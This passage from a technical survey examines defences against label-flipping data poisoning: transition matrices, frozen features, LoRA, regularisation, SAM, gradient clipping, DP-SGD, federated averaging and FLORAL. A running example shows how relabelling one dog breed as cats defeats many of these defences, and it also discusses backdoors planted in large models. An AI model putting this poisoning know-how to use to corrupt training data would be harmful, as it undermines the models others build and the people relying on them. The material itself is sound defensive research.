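A defender who checked a random sample of dogs by hand would find the 20% and enter it in T. The matrix would be the same as for the scattered attack, but forward correction would no longer help. If p is the network's predicted probability of dog, the loss for a "cat" label is −ln(1 − 0.8p), which is lowest at p = 0. Every dog in the targeted group is labelled "cat", so the network learns that these dogs are cats. All other dogs are labelled "dog", and the loss for that label is lowest at p = 1. The network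 therefore fits the poisoned labels perfectly, just as it would without the correction.

A defender who estimated T from the recorded labels wouldn't even find the 20%. The clearest dogs, judged by recorded labels, all come from the untouched 4,000, and almost all of these are labelled "dog". With either the anchor-point method or that of de Juan and colleagues, the defender would therefore find almost no errors among dogs. Training wouldn't push a noise layer that learns its own matrix towards a better estimate, since the identity matrix fits these labels exactly.

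Giving the group its own matrix would represent the attack but not reveal it, because the labels would look the same if the animals really were cats. The defender still needs trusted labels or some other reason to classify the animals as dogs.

### Matching the architecture to the task

A network's structure can supply such a reason, because it makes some labellings easier to learn than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, measured how well an architecture suits a task by splitting both into parts and counting the examples each part of the network needs to learn its part of the task. The part that needs the most examples determines the score, and needing fewer examples means a better fit. They expected a network to resist wrong labels if its architecture suits the true labelling better than it suits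 the errors.

They tested this on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task was to find the largest number of lines meeting at any point. One of their networks adds up a value for each neighbour of a point and then takes the maximum over all points. These built-in steps do almost all the computation, and the trainable parts only have to learn constants.

Li and colleagues then added random errors, averaging 10, to every label in the training set. The network's answers were badly wrong, as expected when the labels are all shifted in the same direction. But the values in its last hidden layer still varied almost linearly with the true answers, so a simple model trained on a few clean labels could recover those answers. They therefore measure a network's robustness by training a linear classifier on its internal features, using a small clean set, and testing how well the classifier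 performs.

Their theorem covers errors that depend on the same features as the true labels, as class-conditional errors do. If the true labels are a linear function of those features and the network learns good features from clean data, it also learns good features from the noisy data. Its predictions can still be wrong. In the attack on one breed, a well-chosen architecture might still learn features that identify the animals as dogs, but its final layer would classify them as cats until the defender retrained that layer on trusted labels that included some dogs of that breed.

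Architecture also affects how well other defences work. Li and colleagues found that DivideMix helped greatly when the network suited the task, but barely helped or lowered accuracy when it did not.

### Frozen features and a small classifier

An attacker who controls only labels can't affect features that the defender learns without labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, the image network that XMix also uses. They used ordinary logistic regression, as if every label were correct, and chose its settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels.

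The table compares their test accuracy (%) with two more elaborate methods on labels from human annotators.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Frozen DINOv2 features, linear classifier | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |

Part of the advantage comes from the quality of the features, which DINOv2 had learned from other images. Zhu and colleagues separated this from the rest of the advantage by varying the share of random label errors. As errors increased, the accuracy of a large network trained from scratch fell steadily. A linear classifier on raw pixels was inaccurate at every error rate but barely got worse. Better features made the linear classifier more accurate at every error rate, and its accuracy still stayed almost constant as errors increased.

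Simple models aren't always robust to label errors. Patrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which mild symmetric noise reduced linear classifiers to little better than guessing. Features that make the classes easy to separate with a linear boundary avoid this problem.

Zhu and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every learner, including one with frozen features. They compare how clearly the most common recorded label leads the others with how clearly the true class leads. If an image is certainly of class 2 and its recorded label is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0), or 0.3. When the most common recorded label is wrong, the ratio is zero. If images with a ratio near zero make up a share s of the data, no learner that sees only the recorded labels can guarantee an extra error below

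s · (K − 1)/K

The 1,000 relabelled dogs make up 2% of the data, which gives a limit of 1.8% for ten classes. Training on the recorded labels as if they were clean guarantees an extra error of at most 2%, plus a term that shrinks with more data, provided that the model can represent the best predictor of the recorded labels. Elaborate label-noise methods can therefore improve on this worst-case guarantee by almost nothing. In the human-labelled set with 40% errors, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the most common recorded label was wrong for no more than 4% of images. This helps to explain why ignoring the errors works so well there. An attacker would try to make the share of images whose most common label is wrong as large as the flip budget allows.

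With frozen features, the attack on one breed depends on a linear boundary being able to separate that breed from other dogs, which is easier when the features distinguish breeds well. But a model with frozen features takes little compute to retrain, so it suits voting ensembles trained on separate parts of the data. It is also simple enough for kernel methods to certify some of its predictions.

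### Low-rank fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a large pretrained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds a trainable update. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the update is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, where the rank r is small. A rank-8 update to a 768 × 768 matrix has 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 degrees of freedom, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix.

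Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, proved that the update can't fit some labellings once the number of training examples exceeds r(d + k − r). This limits how many arbitrary errors a model can memorise, but it doesn't establish much about chosen flips. The theorem doesn't identify which labellings the update can't fit, and relabelling one breed follows a simple pattern that needs little capacity. Even scattered flips may fit, since 1,000 flips is well below 12,224 and developers usually adapt several matrices at once.

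A second result concerns the best rank. A higher rank can represent the task more accurately but also fits more of the noise. Steele found that the best rank is proportional to

( n / (d(1 + η)) )^(1/(2a + 1))

where n is the number of examples, η the error rate and a a measure of how well a low-rank update can approximate the task. With a = 1, going from clean labels to 2% errors lowers the best rank by less than 1%, and 40% errors lower it by only about 11%. The formula therefore gives a defender little reason to change the rank because of suspected poisoning.

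Steele's experiments used only symmetric noise. On news articles with up to 60% of the labels wrong, LoRA adapters of rank 2 and 4 couldn't fit all the wrong labels, while adapters of rank 32 and 64 came close to fitting every label when 40% were wrong. With 30% wrong, rank 8 worked best, and plain cross-entropy reached 91.5% accuracy, about the same as label smoothing and Co-Teaching. Steele didn't compare LoRA with training all the weights, so the results don't separate the effect of low rank on robustness from that of pretraining.

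Two other designs use a second adapter to isolate wrong labels. Steele trained adapters of rank 4 and 16 side by side and flagged the examples that only the larger one could fit. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) trains one adapter to absorb correct labels and another to absorb wrong ones, much as a noise layer absorbs errors in place of the classifier. In its tests on questions with 20% wrong labels, the "clean" adapter memorised fewer wrong labels than an ordinary model, and the "noisy" one memorised more. Like DivideMix, both designs need wrong labels to be harder to learn than correct ones. Comparing Steele's adapters would therefore miss an error that both can learn, such as one breed of dog being labelled as a cat.

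### Regularisation strength

Regularisation restricts a network without changing its structure. The most common form adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and the defender sets λ to control how closely the model can fit the labels.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculated the effect for kernel ridge regression, a method that behaves much like a very wide neural network. Suppose that m of n training examples are nearly identical and all have the same wrong label, which the model treats as a number y. If other examples have little influence nearby, these m examples change the model's output for a similar input by about

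y · m / (m + nλ)

with the similarity scaled to 1. For 1,000 poisoned examples among 50,000, the change is 0.91y when λ = 0.002 and 0.33y when λ = 0.04.

In the attack on one breed, the other 4,000 dogs also matter. A simplified linear model shows how. Let dogs have the value +1 and cats −1, and ignore all other animals. The model gives a weight a to a feature that all dogs share and a weight b to one that only the targeted breed has. It then minimises

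4,000(a − 1)² + 1,000(a + b + 1)² + c(a² + b²)

where c = nλ. Without regularisation, the solution is a = 1 and b = −2, so the targeted dogs score −1 and the model calls them cats. Once c exceeds 2,000, or λ exceeds 0.04, their score becomes positive. At c = 4,000 it is 0.09, while the other dogs score 0.36. The penalty has made it too costly to treat the breed as an exception.

The same setting would also override correct labels on genuine exceptions, such as 1,000 cats that looked like dogs. Using strong regularisation means assuming that unusual labels in small groups of examples are mistakes.

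Granziol studied a different penalty, on how quickly the loss changes as an image's pixels change. He proved for kernel regression that strengthening this penalty always reduces the model's ability to fit its training data, including the correct labels. In tests with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty made backdoors less effective but always lowered accuracy on clean images. Randomly cropping and mirroring the training images alone did little to stop the backdoors, but combining these changes with the penalty forced the attacker to poison far more data. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 raised accuracy but also strengthened the backdoor. The attacks added a visible trigger to the images as well as changing their labels, so these results may not apply to backdoors created by changing labels alone.

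A fixed λ is a poor choice when the amount of poison is unknown. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) found that setting λ too high lowered accuracy when there was no attack, and setting it too low left the model vulnerable to poisoning. The paper's method instead adjusts λ during training to minimise the loss on a small trusted set. The attacker in the tests knew this set and the tuning procedure, and could alter the features of the poisoned examples as well as flip their labels.

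The tuned value of λ rose with the amount of poison, which reduced the damage without harming accuracy on clean data. In deep networks, the attack affected later layers more, and using separate values of λ for different layers helped. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concluded that earlier studies, which held λ constant, had made attacks look more powerful than they are against a defender who tunes it. Cross-validation on the untrusted data can't replace the trusted set, because the held-out folds would contain poison too.

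Their attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, which can be measured well on a small trusted set, but a subgroup is harder to protect. A random trusted set of 500 images would contain about ten of the 1,000 targeted dogs. Misclassifying all ten would lower measured accuracy by 2 points, but the standard error at 95% accuracy is about 1 point. The tuning might therefore miss the attack unless the defender deliberately included more images from small groups.

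## Choosing and restraining the optimiser

The optimiser turns gradients into parameter changes, so it influences which patterns a network learns first and how much a single example can change the network. A defender can stop training early, choose an optimiser that makes the network memorise less, or cap the influence of each example. Researchers have tested most of these measures only on random label errors. Differentially private training has a proof that also covers labels an attacker chooses to flip, but the proof is useful only when few labels are flipped.

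### Early learning and early stopping

Networks often fit correct labels before wrong ones, and DivideMix and the robust losses both depend on this. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan, 2024) describes the mechanism in linear models. At the start of training, every label has about the same pull on the model, so the correct majority sets the direction. In the running example, the correct labels start with a total pull of 44,100 and the flipped ones with 900. The pull of the correct labels fades as the network fits them, and the flipped labels have the larger total pull once the network gives the correct ones an average probability of about 0.98. With 40% symmetric noise, this would happen at about 0.38.

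Under heavy random label noise, test accuracy tends to peak partway through training and then fall, so stopping near the peak keeps the network from memorising many of the wrong labels. With 2% of labels flipped, stopping early helps less, because the network has learned most of what it can by the time the flipped labels dominate training. Stopping much earlier would prevent the network from learning correctly labelled images that are rare or hard to classify.

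Early stopping could also help against some chosen flips. In the earlier linear model of the attack on one breed, a weight a applies to all dogs and a weight b only to the targeted breed, whose 1,000 dogs all have the label "cat". Suppose training starts with both weights at zero, uses very small steps and has no regularisation. The other 4,000 dogs dominate at first, so the targeted dogs' score, a + b, rises to 0.17. It then falls, dropping below zero when the other dogs' score reaches about 0.66, and ends at −1. Stopping before the targeted dogs' score fell below zero would give a model that classified every dog correctly.

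It is hard to know when to stop training, because accuracy on held-out labels is as misleading here as it was for tuning generalised cross-entropy. A real network might also learn the breed sooner than this model does, and the attack in *BadLabel* is designed to reverse the usual order of learning.

Networks can fit wrong labels before right ones even without an attacker. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with a share of the training answers replaced at random. The networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones under every optimiser tested, and the gap was wider when wrong answers were rarer. Liu and Lu computed each update from the whole training set, so the same wrong labels pushed the network in the same direction at every step.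 Because there were few of them, each update improved the fit to a wrong label more than to a correct one. Small batches contain different wrong labels at each step, which weakens or removes the effect.

The same reversal lasted only one pass over the data on images of handwritten digits. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after the first pass, then 6.5% and 46.3% after the second. Each pass was a single update, and guessing among ten classes would match about 10% of the wrong labels, so the network had probably learned little about them.

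The arithmetic networks are stronger evidence against stopping early as a general rule. They fitted all their training labels long before they became accurate on new sums, so early stopping would have produced a poor model. Some networks had also learned more than their accuracy showed. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect accuracy by keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. This filter relies on the periodic structure of modular arithmetic, so it can't be applied directly to photographs.

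### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plain update described at the start, applied to small batches. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which dates from 2020, looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each update has two steps:

v = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

θ ← θ − a · ∇L(θ + v)

SAM's first step finds a nearby point, at distance ρ from the current parameters, where the loss is higher. The second step computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters. SAM therefore needs two gradients per update, which doubles the computation.

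SAM's inventors designed it to improve accuracy on clean data, but its largest gains came with random label errors. In *SAMPa*, Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024) compared SAM with SGD on CIFAR-10. They gave SGD twice as many passes over the data to match SAM's computation, and kept the version of each model with the best validation accuracy. The table shows test accuracy (%).

| Random label errors | SGD | SAM |
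|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 20% | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| 40% | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| 60% | 76.3 | 83.8 |
| 80% | 44.4 | 48.0 |

The running example's 2% is close to the top row, where the two methods perform almost equally. Baek and colleagues studied 1-SAM, a variant that computes a separate shift v for each example. With 30% random label errors on CIFAR-10, its best test accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than SGD's.

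Baek and colleagues explain part of the effect with a two-class linear model. For each example, the shift lowers the score of the recorded label by ρ‖x‖, so the model seems less certain of that label than it is. This greatly strengthens the pull of labels the model already fits but barely changes the pull of labels it contradicts. If the score falls by 1, the pull of a correct label with a probability of 0.99 rises from 0.010 to 0.027, while that of a flipped label with a probability of 0.001 stays at almost 1. The total pull of the 49,000 correct labels would then rise from 490 to about 1,310, enough to outweigh the 1,000 flipped labels.

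The same reweighting would help a clustered attack. Suppose the model has learned the label frequencies among the 1,200 targeted dogs, so it gives each dog a 0.83 probability of being a cat. Under cross-entropy, the 1,000 "cat" labels and the 200 "dog" labels then balance, because each group exerts a total pull of 167. The shift raises the pull of the "cat" labels to 352 and that of the "dog" labels to 186, so the model becomes more certain that the dogs are cats.

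In deep networks, however, this reweighting contributes little. The gradient for an example is the product of the difference between the prediction and the label and the Jacobian, which measures how the network's output changes with its parameters. Baek and colleagues kept nearly all of SAM's benefit when they applied its shift only to the Jacobian, but accuracy barely improved when they applied it only to the other factor.

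Baek and colleagues showed that, in a two-layer linear network, shifting the Jacobian has roughly the same effect as penalising large hidden activations and large last-layer weights. These penalties keep the network's outputs small, so correctly labelled examples keep some of their loss and continue to influence training. Adding the penalties to SGD recovered much, but not all, of SAM's advantage in deep networks. They attribute SAM's robustness to the path it takes during training, because its accuracy peaks long before the loss settles. Such a penalty might also make it harder to learn one breed as an exception, but they tested only random errors.

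*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2026) examines individual entries of the gradient. When a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one from the same class share a feature, their labels pull the feature's weight in opposite directions. Late in training the wrong label pulls harder, but SAM strengthens the correct pull by more. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for both examples, the correct pull is 0.1 and the wrong one is 0.9, so the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.80. Lowering the score of each recorded label by 1 changes the pulls to 0.23 and 0.96, which reduces the net pull to 0.73.

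Luong and colleagues then trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. SAM shrank between 35% and 45% of the gradient's entries compared with SGD, and these entries increasingly pointed in the direction that fits the wrong labels. When the researchers restored those entries to their SGD values, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels by the end of training, compared with about 30% under SAM. Its accuracy on the correctly labelled training images hardly changed.

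This experiment is good evidence that the shrunken entries matter for random errors. Why they shrink is less certain, because the proof uses a linear model in which SAM can act only through the factor that Baek and colleagues found unimportant in deep networks. Luong and colleagues built a variant, SANER, that shrinks the same entries further, and report higher accuracy than with SAM across several datasets and types of noise. Neither paper tested label flips chosen by an attacker.

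### SGD, AdamW and Muon

Many developers train with Adam or AdamW, which scale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients but differ in how they apply weight decay. *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (Koyun, 2026) compared both with SGD on CIFAR-10, training for 50 passes over the data with some labels randomly replaced. The table gives test accuracy (%).

| Method | Clean | 20% replaced | 40% replaced | Loss from clean to 40% |
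|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 86.6 | 83.1 | 78.4 | 8.2 |
| Adam | 83.0 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 7.0 |
| AdamW | 82.1 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 8.5 |
| AdamW with generalised cross-entropy | 80.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 3.4 |

SGD was the most accurate at every noise level, but it led AdamW by nearly as much on clean labels as on noisy ones, so the results do not show that it resists wrong labels better. It was better suited to this short training run, for which its learning rate was tuned separately. Changing the loss affected robustness much more than changing the optimiser. Koyun also modified AdamW to take larger steps for parameters whose gradients keep the same sign and smaller steps for the rest. This raised accuracy by 1.4 points with 40% of labels replaced, but also by 0.8 points on clean labels.

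Muon is a newer optimiser that several developers of large language models have adopted. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix and spreads every update across nearly all of the matrix's directions. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) suspected that this would make rote memorisation easier, since updates from AdamW and SGD concentrate on fewer directions. They trained language models on a mixture of ordinary text and sequences with shuffled word order, which a model can only memorise. They then gave each model 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training sequence and had it predict the next token.

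The model trained with Muon reproduced the next token of shuffled sequences 65.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for AdamW and 32.9% for SGD. On ordinary text, the order was reversed, with 88.9% for Muon, 90.1% for AdamW and 93.4% for SGD. Muon still had the lowest training loss, so a defender who chose an optimiser by that measure would have picked the one that memorised the largest share of the corrupted data. All three models learned ordinary text before shuffled text.

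Shuffled text is like random label errors in that no pattern explains it. Because a clustered attack has a pattern, an optimiser that favours learning patterns over memorising examples would not obviously stop the model from learning it.

### Which gradients to clip

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a maximum length τ to that length. Developers use it to keep training stable. Wrong labels often produce large gradients, but the usual version of clipping doesn't reduce their influence relative to the correct labels in a batch, because it clips the average gradient of the whole batch. In the running example, a batch of 256 images contains about five flipped labels, and clipping shrinks their contribution by the same factor as that of the other images.

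Clipping each example's gradient separately does weaken the flipped labels relative to the correct ones. If no label could pull on its own score with more than 0.1, the 1,000 flips would have a total pull of 100 instead of 999, while the correct labels, at a probability of 0.99, would keep theirs of 490. This delays memorisation but does not remove the pull towards it, because the correct labels' pull continues to fade as the network fits them, while the flips stay at the cap. The flips would outweigh the correct labels once the average probability of correct labels reached about 0.998, compared with 0.98 without clipping.

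*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of clipping does not guarantee robustness even to random errors. For a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping amounts to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line. The new loss still grows without limit as the model becomes more confident that a label is wrong, so a few extreme examples can determine the boundary. The paper showed that, for some datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, symmetric noise makes the linear classifier that minimises the new loss no better than guessing.

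They then found a version that works. Cross-entropy changes with the labelled class's probability p at the rate −1/p, and they cap the size of this rate at τ before it passes through the softmax function. The resulting loss is

−ln p, if p is greater than 1/τ

ln τ + 1 − τp, otherwise

The pull of an improbable label is then τp(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. With τ = 10, the truck relabelled as a deer has a pull of 0.01 instead of 0.999, and a correct label with a probability of 0.99 keeps its pull of 0.01. The total pull becomes 490 for the correct labels and 10 for the flipped ones. Generalised cross-entropy has a similar effect but doesn't cap the rate.

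This loss can't exceed ln τ + 1, or 3.3 for τ = 10. Menon and colleagues used this bound to limit the harm from symmetric noise, and the earlier argument for bounded losses shows that it also limits the harm from flips chosen by an attacker. If some network could fit all the correct labels and 2% of labels were flipped, the best-fitting network with τ = 10 would misclassify at most 19% of the training images. With τ = 2, the limit would be 10%, but the network would learn more slowly at the start. For ten classes, an image's initial pull is 0.9 with either cross-entropy or τ = 10, but only 0.18 with τ = 2. As with the other bounded losses, the limit applies only to the average error across the training images.

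The best threshold, τ, can change during training. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fits two bell curves to the losses, as DivideMix does, and treats the examples in the curve with the higher average as mislabelled. At each step it sets τ to keep the ratio between the average clipped gradients of wrong and correct labels near a preset value. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the adjustable threshold reached 85.2% accuracy, against 84.6% for a fixed one. The gap was much larger with input-dependent errors, at 78.3% against 44.2%. A clustered attack would mislead this method in the same way as it would DivideMix.

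### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure's result can depend on any one person's data. Its most common form for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). As *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains, it makes two changes to ordinary SGD:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shrinks any that is longer than C.
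2. It adds random noise to the gradients, with a standard deviation of σC.

Clipping each example's gradient caps that example's influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Clipping also limits how far a few flipped labels can move the parameters, and some robustness certificates rely on this limit.

Training is now random, so the same data can produce different models. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

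P(model from D′ is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(model from D is in S) + δ

for all such datasets and sets. Here ε measures the privacy loss, with smaller values meaning stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a guarantee against poisoning. Let S contain the models that the attacker wants, such as all those that call the targeted dogs cats. An attacker who changes k examples can do so one at a time, and each change multiplies the probability of a model in S by at most e^ε. If δ is zero, k changes therefore multiply it by at most

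e^(kε)

The attacker may change inputs as well as labels, and may know the data, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise actually drawn. The guarantee therefore covers label flips chosen by the attacker. It also covers any bad behaviour that can be defined, including responding to a backdoor trigger.

With 10 flips and ε = 0.1, the factor is e¹, or about 2.7. An outcome that had a 1% chance with clean labels has at most a 2.7% chance after the attack. With the 1,000 flips of the running example, even a stricter ε of 0.01 gives a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The limit on that outcome's probability is then far above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

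Bringing the factor back to 2.7 for 1,000 flips would require ε = 0.001. The model could then learn very little about small groups, because the guarantee limits the effect of correct labels as much as that of flipped ones. Suppose it correctly identifies 1,000 animals as dogs in 99% of training runs. If the animals were really cats and had correct labels, the data would look the same as it does after the attack, so the guarantee would limit the chance of calling them cats to about 2.7%.

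The noise in DP-SGD requires a positive δ, which adds at most

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

to the probability. With δ at one in 100,000, this comes to only 0.02 percentage points for 10 flips at ε = 0.1, but 1.7 points for 1,000 flips at ε = 0.001. The allowance for failure must therefore shrink as the flip budget grows.

Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler private methods, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. The attacks succeeded when they altered enough examples, but did less damage than the theory permits. They changed numerical features and, in regression tasks, numerical labels, so the results don't measure resistance to flipped class labels.

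### What clipping and noise achieve in practice

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) used differentially private optimisers to resist poisoning, whether or not the settings gave any useful privacy. The researchers noticed that poisoned examples tend to have gradients that are larger than those of clean examples and point in different directions, and used the optimisers to reduce these differences.

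In one experiment, a linear classifier learned to distinguish photographs of dresses and coats from data with up to 40 randomly mislabelled examples added for every 100 clean ones. At the highest level, the classifier lost 2.8% of its original accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with each gradient clipped to a length of 4. Lower limits worked no better, and adding noise to the clipped gradients lowered accuracy further. These results are consistent with the proof by Menon and colleagues, which shows only that clipping fails on some datasets.

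Clipping failed against a stronger attack that also alters inputs. At the same level of poisoning, the unprotected classifier lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and one with gradients clipped to a length of 2 lost 21.7%. Hong and colleagues had more success defending against targeted attacks that subtly alter images and leave their labels plausible. Private training blocked attacks that used a single poisoned image, and attacks that used several needed more images to succeed. None of these experiments tested label flips chosen to do the most harm, so they don't show how well clipping resists such flips.

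*Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, was used to test DP-SGD on a much larger model, with three billion parameters. With ε = 1, DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor when there were few poisoned records, and lowered test accuracy by less than eight points. It did not constrain a backdoor planted with 3,367 records. Capping each record's gradient has little effect on the sum when that many similar records push the model in the same direction. The clustered attack works for the same reason, since its 1,000 "cat" labels still outnumber the 200 "dog" labels by five to one after clipping.

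At ε = 1, the factor in the guarantee reaches 22,000 for 10 poisoned records, so practical protection can extend well beyond what the proof covers. It is unclear how much of that protection comes from privacy. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) recounts an argument by Jagielski and Oprea that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning, and that DP-SGD's robustness may come from settings other than the noise. *Amulet* also cites work in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

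### Training spread over many clients

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, keep their own data and send model updates to a central server, which usually averages them. A malicious client could send an extreme update that ruins the average, so robust aggregation rules limit or discard unusual updates. For example, a trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest client updates to each parameter and averages the rest.

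These rules can do more harm than good when the attacker can only change labels. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers clients that have wrong labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. It proves for a simple classifier that wrong labels can move such a client's update only a limited distance, and its experiments suggest the same is true of neural networks. An honest client, however, may send an unusual update because its data differ from everyone else's. A robust rule may discard that update and lose information that no other client has.

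Suppose eight honest clients send an update of 0 for some parameter, and a ninth honest client, which holds all the photographs of a rare class, sends 9. The correct average is 1. If a tenth client with poisoned labels sends −1, the plain average is 0.8, while a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 0. If the tenth client could send −1,000, the plain average would be about −99 and the trimmed mean would still be 0. Robust aggregation makes sense against an attacker who can send an update that extreme, but wrong labels alone cannot normally produce one.

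Peng and colleagues proved that when clients' data differ enough, the bound on error is smaller for plain averaging than for several leading robust rules. Averaging's error is then also within a constant factor of the best that any rule could achieve, whatever the share of poisoned clients. The result holds for any labels on the poisoned clients, so it covers chosen flips as well as random ones. In experiments with up to 10% of clients poisoned, averaging also outperformed the robust rules. When clients have similar data, honest updates resemble one another, so discarding outliers does less harm.

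Plain averaging does not reduce the harm from flipped labels. If 50 clients each compute a gradient on all 1,000 of their CIFAR-10 images, the average of those gradients equals the gradient for the whole dataset. A client that mislabels all 1,000 of its images then has as much influence as an annotator who flips the same labels in ordinary training. The defender still needs a robust loss or some other protection. The guarantee covers only the average error over honest clients.

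## Training against simulated label attacks

A defender can also flip labels during training, choosing flips that a real attacker might choose, so that the finished model depends less on any small set of labels. This applies adversarial training to labels. Researchers originally developed adversarial training to make networks resist small changes to their inputs. Neither of the two methods below has a guarantee against random errors or chosen flips, so the evidence for them is experimental.

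### FLORAL

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, introduced FLORAL, which trains a support vector machine (SVM) against a simulated attacker. FLORAL measures each training example's influence by λ, the size of its weight in the SVM's score. This is zero for examples safely on the correct side of the boundary, and reaches its maximum, C, for examples inside the gap or on the wrong side. Each round of training has four steps:

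1. The simulated attacker ranks the training examples by λ and lists the top B.
2. It picks k examples from the list at random and flips their recorded labels. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. The model takes one gradient step on the altered labels. This raises the weight of examples that the current model fits poorly and lowers the weight of those it fits well.
4. The model moves the new weights to the nearest values that an SVM allows. Each must lie between 0 and C, and the two classes must have equal total weight.

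The next round starts from the recorded labels, with a new ranking. Because B is 2k, an example that stays on the list has its recorded label in about half the rounds and the opposite label in the rest. Its label therefore has little influence on average, although the example stays in the training set.

This helps when the most influential labels are the wrong ones. In the scattered attack on an SVM that separates dogs from cats, most of the dogs around each flipped one are correctly labelled, so the SVM still classifies the flipped dogs as dogs and gives their wrong labels the maximum weight. Those labels reach the top of the list, and the simulated attacker flips about half of them back in each round. In the clustered attack, the SVM learns that the targeted dogs are cats, so the 200 correct labels in that group have the maximum weight and rank above the 1,000 flips. FLORAL would then weaken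 the correct labels first.

### Why FLORAL doesn't maximise the loss

Bal and colleagues reject the obvious approach, a zero-sum game, for three reasons. In this game, the simulated attacker chooses the label flips that raise the model's loss the most, and the model is trained to minimise that worst-case loss, so each side gains exactly what the other loses.

The SVM's hinge loss is an upper bound on the number of errors, so raising it does not necessarily cause more errors. One misclassified example with a loss of 4 adds more to the total than three with a loss of 1.2 each. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) showed that using such a bound in place of the error count removes all robustness guarantees in adversarial training on altered inputs. Its method gives the attacker and the model different objectives, as does FLORAL.

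Maximising the hinge loss would also select examples far from the boundary, where wrong labels are easy to recognise. Bal and colleagues expect flips among the support vectors, which determine the boundary, to do more damage. They also object that a simulated attacker would need too much computation to find the set of flips that most reduces the gap between the classes. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose 25 labels out of 500. Sorting the examples by λ avoids this search.

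In FLORAL, the model minimises the usual SVM objective, while the simulated attacker maximises the total weight of the examples it flips. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the model moves first and the attacker responds.

### What the stability theorem proves

At an equilibrium of this game, the simulated attacker's labels are its best response to the model's weights, and another training step on those labels leaves the weights unchanged. Bal and colleagues proved that if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, the weights stay nearby and converge to it. Near the equilibrium, the same examples stay at the top of the ranking, so the attacker's labels stop changing and training becomes gradient descent on a fixed dataset.

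The theorem doesn't quite describe the algorithm. It assumes that the simulated attacker always flips the top k examples, whereas FLORAL picks k at random from a longer list. It also assumes no ties in the ranking. But an SVM gives the same maximum weight to every example inside the gap or on the wrong side, and poisoned data can easily contain more than k such examples.

The proof has a further gap. It needs a constant κ to be less than 1, and Bal and colleagues say that small steps ensure this. For the kernel in their experiments and a small step size a, their definition gives

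κ = 1 − a + aS

where S is the largest total similarity between any one example and all the others. This is less than 1 only if S is, whatever the step size, and in a dense dataset S is far larger. The conclusion may still hold, because training on fixed labels is a convex problem, but it would need a different proof.

Even a complete proof would show only that training converges, not how accurate the model is at the equilibrium or how many real label flips it can withstand.

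### Results on Moon and IMDB

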